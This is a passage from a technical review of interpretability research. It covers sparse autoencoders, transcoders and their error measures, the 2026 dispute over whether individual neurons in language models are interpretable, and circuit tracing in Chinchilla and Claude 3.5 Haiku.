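The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises feature activation. Without the second term, the SAE could reconstruct $h$ perfectly from hundreds of features at once, none of which need be interpretable. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

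The penalty makes the SAE's reconstructions less accurate. Suppose that $h$ is $(3, 4)$, a vector of length 5, and that the SAE has a feature pointing in the same direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation of $z = 5$ would reconstruct $h$ perfectly. But with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 4.5$, so the SAE returns $(2.7, 3.6)$, which has the right direction but is 10% too short. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe that it significantly harms SAEs.

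The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Separate features for the two axes would need activations of 3 and 4 to rebuild the same vector, a total of 7, whereas the diagonal feature needs only 5. Training therefore favours a single feature for two concepts that often occur together, whether or not the model processes them as one.

Newer designs avoid shrinkage by limiting how many features are active rather than how strongly they activate. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. Its penalty depends on the number of active features, so it can use more of them on a complicated token than on a simple one. Both designs still sacrifice some accuracy for sparsity.

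### Transcoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one place but not how the model arrived at it. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU or one of its newer replacements, and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations. The transcoder has the same form as the MLP, but it has many more hidden units and only a few are active at a time. If researchers hold the attention patterns and the rescaling between stages fixed, one transcoder feature's direct effect on the input to another in a later layer is its activation times a constant. This makes transcoders more convenient than SAEs for tracing a computation. McDougall and colleagues also give many of their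 transcoders a skip connection, an extra term $W_{\mathrm{skip}}h$ that handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. This makes reconstruction more accurate for the same number of active features.

Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models often spread a feature over several neighbouring layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer captures only a piece of it. (A dictionary is the full set of features that an SAE or transcoder has learned.) A cross-layer transcoder lets the features of each layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

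$$\hat y_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell$$

This needs a separate decoder for every pair of layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the model's depth.

### Measuring the reconstruction error

In the example above, the error is $(0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5, or 10 percent of the length of $h$. The usual scores square the lengths first. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which studies why SAEs improve with size at different rates in different layers, uses the normalised squared error:

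$$\frac{\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\|h\|^2} = \frac{0.25}{25} = 0.01$$

An SAE can therefore leave only 1 percent of the variance unexplained while its vectors are off by 10 percent of their length. Similarly, 10 percent unexplained corresponds to an error of about 32 percent in length, and 35 percent unexplained to about 59 percent. (Many papers measure distances from the average activation instead of from zero, which makes no difference here if the average is zero.)

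Squared error also weights every direction equally, although the model may depend heavily on a small component of the activation. Researchers therefore replace $h$ with $\hat h$ while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. The two measures can give different results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with targets of 80 and 160 active features per token. The higher target barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

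Results also vary by location in the model. He et al. found that SAEs on attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less well than SAEs on the residual stream or MLP outputs. In Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall et al. found that replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction did the most damage, even though unexplained variance was about the same at every location. The two teams read the attention output at slightly different points, which may explain some of the disagreement. A figure from one location in one model is therefore a poor guide to other locations or models.

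### Results at scale

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. At 65 percent, the typical reconstruction error would be more than half the size of the activation's typical deviation from its mean.

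Many of the features were nevertheless easy to recognise. One responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. In a random sample of features, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so most were not simply copies of individual neurons. Randomly chosen features were also easier to describe than randomly chosen neurons, though some researchers have since argued again for neurons as units of explanation.

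The dictionaries were far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rough rule, an SAE with N working features had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that appeared about once in every N tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an even chance would then require about a billion working features, some 80 times as many as the largest SAE had.

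A missing feature does not prove that the reconstruction lacks the information, because several features can express a concept together. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. But Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found too few features by orders of magnitude, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet did. This matters for claims that a model lacks something, since a rare and dangerous behaviour might have no feature of its own.

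Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on a late layer of GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computation. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on an older scale, where 0 percent is the loss with all activations set to zero and 100 percent is the original loss. Scores on that scale are inflated because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction scores high. The comparison with training computation is more informative, and it suggests that the SAE missed much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model.

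Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the share of variance left unexplained by SAEs of different sizes:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the number active at a time. With 16 million features and 32 active, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20, so about 30 percent of the variance remains unexplained. Ten times as many features would reduce the first term to 0.07. The second term does not depend on $n$, so if the formula holds at larger sizes, adding features would never bring the total below about 20 percent. With 128 active features, this minimum is still about 18 percent. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

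The public cannot download Claude or GPT-4, so most outside researchers use feature sets for open models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models but cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest. Alibaba Cloud has released Qwen-Scope, which has 14 sets of SAEs for seven models from its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Another group, He and colleagues, trained SAEs for versions of Qwen3 tuned to follow instructions.

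| Model | Layers covered | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | The middle one | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| GPT-4 (2024) | One, five sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters (2025) | All | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned (2026) | All | 16,000 and 65,000 |

The open sets cover many more layers than the SAEs of 2024, but their dictionaries are smaller. If Anthropic's rule about frequency also applies to the open sets, they will lack features for many concepts that the larger dictionaries could capture. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

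### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an SAE's error, the part of the activations it misses, can be partly predicted and so is not just random noise. They studied 329 SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For each SAE they fitted linear regressions that predicted the error from the original activation, and tested them on about 97,000 other tokens. The regressions explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length for most SAEs, and between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error vector itself. Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

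Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that the linear regression predicted and the remainder, which they called nonlinear error. The linear part shrank as SAEs grew, as expected if it contained features that larger SAEs find. But in the middle layers they examined most closely, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size however many features the SAE had, as long as the number of active features was fixed. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and had features that were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

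One possible reason is that some concepts are not single directions. Researchers have found circular representations in larger language models, somewhat like those in the modular-addition networks, and an SAE can only approximate a circle using separate directions. Gao and colleagues suggested instead that the activations might contain unstructured noise. The distinction matters for safety because missing noise would do no harm, but an SAE of any size would miss a concept in a form that SAEs cannot represent.

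Defenders can point out that the error is less damaging than it first seemed. An early study found that SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same length, which suggested that SAEs were missing something especially important. Two later studies found that this difference disappeared when the random errors pointed from one real activation towards another. This is a fairer comparison because real activations vary more in some directions than in others.

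Researchers have also tried to reduce the error directly. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features, but this lowered the nonlinear error only slightly. They reduced it more by predicting it from the SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their SAEs and transcoders with a second objective, which penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. This is meant to capture the parts of the activation that affect the model's output, even if other parts go unexplained.

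### Splitting and absorption

The list of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific than the original. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can be useful, as when a feature for the word "bank" divides into one for investment banks and another for river banks. But it means that researchers can't determine how many concepts a model has by counting an SAE's features, and that switching off one feature may leave ten closely related ones active.

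Some features in larger dictionaries are new rather than fragments of features in smaller ones. For example, the two larger SAEs for Sonnet had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the related features of the smallest. Splitting can also be seen as a choice of resolution, like the choice between a map of a country and a map of a city. On this view, splitting is a problem mainly for claims that a particular feature is *the* model's representation of something.

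Feature absorption is more serious, because it makes a feature unreliable even at its own level of detail. Barez and colleagues give the example of an SAE with a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on the word "short". A more specific feature for "short" activates instead, and its direction already includes part of the general feature's direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. Two separate features would need a total activation of 2 to represent the word, while a single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the model's activation equally well with only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Penalties that count active features also favour the single feature, since it replaces two.

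A reader who sees the label "starts with S" would reasonably assume that the feature is active on all such words. If the label were "intends to deceive", the exceptions could matter a lot, and looking at the texts on which the feature is active would not reveal them. Researchers can test for absorption by training a probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly, the feature is inactive, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe. This test requires knowing the concept in advance, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

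The main remedy so far is Matryoshka training, which arranges features in nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. General features in the smallest group therefore cannot rely on more specific features outside it to reconstruct part of the activation. Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of this method, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites evidence that it reduces absorption. McDougall and colleagues still list whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve splitting as an open question.

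### Dead features and random seeds

Some features never become active once training is over. Anthropic counted a feature as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of features were dead in the smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features were dead when they took no precautions to prevent this.

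Gao et al. (2024) largely solved the problem of dead features, which never activate. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that uses dead features to reconstruct what the other features miss. Only 7 percent of the 16 million features in their GPT-4 sparse autoencoder (SAE) were dead. Dead features waste computation, but they do not mislead researchers about what the working features mean.

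Differences between training runs are harder to dismiss. An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and training data but different seeds often share fewer than half their features. Common and clearly defined features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a good deal. A feature that appears in one run but not another may still track something real, but it can hardly be *the* unit in which the model computes.

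Theory suggests why this happens. If the activations are sparse combinations of a true set of directions, dictionary learning can reliably recover that set when the directions are close to perpendicular. But when many of them are similar, several combinations can produce the same activation. Barez and colleagues think such similarity is probably unavoidable in large language models. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. Researchers have also obtained interpretable-looking features even from networks with random weights.

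Broad groups of related features are more stable than individual ones, so a claim about a group may still hold when the seed changes. Researchers can also train several SAEs and keep only the features that recur, though this takes more compute. Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs trained with different seeds for this kind of comparison. A more drastic option is to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE and force the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. This makes the features recoverable but changes the model that researchers set out to explain. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximation among several, and checking by intervention that a feature has the effect its label implies.

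Variation between random seeds also makes it harder to tell whether newer SAE designs are better. Gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength, reconstruct activations better than the original design at the same sparsity. But few comparisons of designs account for seed variation, and Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on practical tasks. After Google DeepMind's own negative results on safety tasks, McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were now less interested in new SAE designs than in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour.

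### Too many features to read

Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers look for active features in transcripts where a model behaved worryingly, then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. But even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, and many concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

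Researchers in the company's fellows programme averaged the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one conversation, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, whereas the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

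They then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. It chose the turn-averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary ones. Averaging makes a transcript quicker to review but discards details that distinguish one turn from another. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

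## Neurons as the units of explanation

Neurons are part of the model itself, whereas the features of an SAE or transcoder belong to a second network that only approximates it. Using neurons therefore requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Even so, researchers avoided them for several years. In 2026, four studies argued that the neurons of recent language models are much easier to understand than most of the field believed.

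### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity seemed even worse in language models. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, cites two discouraging measurements from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project Cammarata had started used language models to explain neurons. By its most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable. A low score alone doesn't show whether the neuron has no single meaning or the explanation was poor.

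Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two further reasons for the move to learned features. Models seemed to change how they represent a concept from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. They also seemed to spread each fact over many neurons.

### The two sides of a gated neuron

In the original transformer, a neuron's activation is never negative. Most current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of incoming weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the version called SwiGLU, which Llama and OLMo use. If $x$ is the rescaled residual stream, the neuron's activation is

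$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. Suppose that $w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x$ is 3, which Swish turns into 2.86. If $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x$ is 2, the activation is 5.7, and if it is −2, the activation is −5.7. With a gate value of −3, the activation would be only about 0.3 in size either way.

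A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector or subtract it, and the two can have quite different effects on later layers. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles and often describe each pole separately. This makes neurons look somewhat less polysemantic, because a neuron with a different function at each pole is polysemantic by the older definition but now counts as two poles with one function each.

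The direction that opens a neuron's gate can also differ from the direction the neuron adds to the residual stream. Some neurons even remove the direction that opens their gate. The older method of reading the texts that activate a neuron can therefore miss the neuron's effect on the stream.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and the research lab Transluce asked whether circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of SAE features. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They paired each sentence with a copy that switched the noun between singular and plural.

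Using 300 such pairs for each of four sentence patterns, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference and 0 means it does no better than a model with every neuron ablated. They also tested the model with the circuit removed, where the ideal score is 0. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 came close to the ideal on both tests.

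Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after $W_2$ has mixed all the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, though, and the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. The count also leaves out the attention heads, which kept running. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

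Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model tuned for chat names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Strengthening or weakening the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer as expected, except in the group for the general idea of a state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that those neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but it doesn't cover most of the circuit. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

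### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

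These figures depend on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related topics like these. When he counted only strong activations in the samples he examined most closely, about 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small.

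The figures also depend on what counts as one job. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", a pattern Cammarata's tool missed because it checked only earlier text. Checking later text as well is sensible, but it gives an auditor more chances to find a common theme, whether or not the theme is real. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough indication and warns against relying on it too heavily.

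Even a small remainder is large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2 to 4 percent would be 65,000 to 131,000 poles. Someone trying to show that the model has no hidden goal could not ignore them.

### Predicting when neurons fire

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

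Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so this doesn't mean 92 percent of the neurons are useless. The researchers kept 320 neurons in each layer for every token, which is still thousands across the whole model. Loss could also rise sharply on rare inputs even though the average rise is small.

The experiment also left alone each layer's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the chosen experts. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons once the shared expert was included. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 percent for the same 2.9 percent rise in loss.

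inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
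| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can have one function no matter how many others are active. But it means a full account of how a model produced one token involves more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to experiment on neurons and describe them. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when it had to distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text, but that is an easy comparison. Few random passages mention any American state, so even the vague description "American places" would probably do well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Distinguishing passages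 about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder.

In a more demanding experiment, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with a simulation based on the description. This reversed 73 percent of the damage that they could have reversed. The figure applies to one neuron at a time, and small errors could build up from layer to layer if thousands were replaced at once.

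The agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Success on newly written text is good evidence that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but other things may activate it too.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their activations, where their descriptions are also most precise. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. Some were polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado also had a rare role involving tornadoes. An auditor looking for rare behaviour would need to know about such roles, which a short description might leave out.

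### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal states into words. In about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows how this differs from the older measure. It adds "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, or the Gospel writer John. Its output is the same in both cases, though someone who read only the texts that activate it would call it polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it fires does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the model gets "John" from the reverse of the output vector.

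The 1 percent figure therefore shows that neurons' contributions are usually coherent, at least as far as they can be put into words using the lens, but not that each neuron responds to only one kind of input. Coherent contributions may be the more useful property for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. The inputs matter more when a neuron is used to detect a topic, because a neuron that also responds to another topic gives false positives.

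Shone and Dunlap also answer the other two objections to neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons without any further training. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

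### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that first persuaded them of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He also has a simpler explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks it responds to a V shape they share.

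He also offers experimental evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts as superposition would lead one to expect. This is probably his best evidence, although it comes from an image classifier, and language models have far more to store.

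He suggests that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The training history explains how these are related, but a researcher who sees only the finished model still has a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated text. A long enough chain of associations could also connect almost anything.

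A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. The first feature activates both neurons equally, and the second activates one neuron positively and the other negatively. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the network has as many neurons as features. Evidence against superposition in one part of a model also doesn't rule it out elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical model but not in the neurons. Information in the stream has to be more compressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 459,000 neurons write to a stream that has 4,096 numbers at each position. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would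 create too much interference. If this is right, researchers could use neurons to study MLPs but still need learned features for the residual stream.

Other researchers still consider neurons a poor choice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet more completely and more interpretably than neurons did. But AlexNet is an old image classifier, and Cammarata argues in part that newer architectures have cleaner neurons. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe polysemanticity as widespread in language models. Their method groups a neuron's activations by meaning, and the resulting explanations match its activations better than explanations written in a single pass. Tigges and colleagues sort activations similarly, so the disagreement is partly about how many neurons have a second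 role that matters.

### Reactions to the essay

According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is hardly more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as difficult as before. Potts is not hostile to the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he wrote that its success stories were increasing fast, and he commented on a draft of the paper by Arora and colleagues. It is fair to call the essay a hunch, since Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis, but the objection applies less to the experiments that Tigges and colleagues published three weeks later.

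*Media Monitor* also reports the objections of Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent because the two measure different things. Describing a neuron is much easier than explaining how it combines with thousands of others to produce an answer. ARC found the same gap even in a network of 16 neurons. Both percentages also depend heavily on what counts as understanding, so neither is precise.

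Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. In reply to the criticism, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Independent checks are therefore especially useful, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent claim by labelling neurons.

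The choice of text matters for any such check. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used and suggested repeating the experiments on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that predicts a neuron's activations well on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, and developers most often need to explain their model's behavior when the input is unusual.

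## Tracing a computation through a large model

To explain how a model arrives at an answer, researchers have to trace which parts influence which others, not just describe its features or neurons one at a time. Early work of this kind used small models, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

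### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers exam questions with four options labelled A to D. Each prompt ended just before the answer's letter, so the correct next token was that letter. Chinchilla got 68 percent of the questions right. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family got 26 percent, about the same as guessing. It got 32 percent when scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seemed able to identify some correct answers but not their letters. The researchers investigated only how Chinchilla finds the letter of the correct answer, not how it identifies that answer, and they used six subjects in which it did particularly well.

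The researchers first calculated how much each attention head and MLP added directly to the logit of the right letter. Of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution. They then copied the activations of these 45 from a run on one question into a run on another. This was enough to make the model mostly choose the letter that was right for the first question.

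The most interesting of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Each letter comes before its answer, and heads can't read later positions, so the position of the letter B can't contain information about the text of answer B. Lieberum and colleagues think the model probably selects an answer first and these heads then look up its letter. Earlier heads bring information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to form their queries.

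Compressing the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions did not make the model worse at the task. The researchers guessed that these dimensions stood for an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should also work with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The three dimensions therefore seem to encode partly the place in the list and partly the particular letters.

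Lieberum and colleagues also had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched individually. They treated each MLP as a single unit, which hides what its neurons do. The existing techniques worked well in a large model for finding the important parts, but much less well for working out what information those parts carry.

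### From a prompt to an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces individual features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

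The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to many layers. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. With ordinary transcoders, the same concept often appears in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read. But in the longer one, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

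Next, the researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs. Each layer of this model works on slightly wrong input from the layers before it, so errors accumulate. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed in the replacement. They also record what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and position, and add it back as an "error node". The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match doesn't show that the features explain the output, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

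As with ordinary transcoders, one feature's direct influence on another is then its activation times a constant:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

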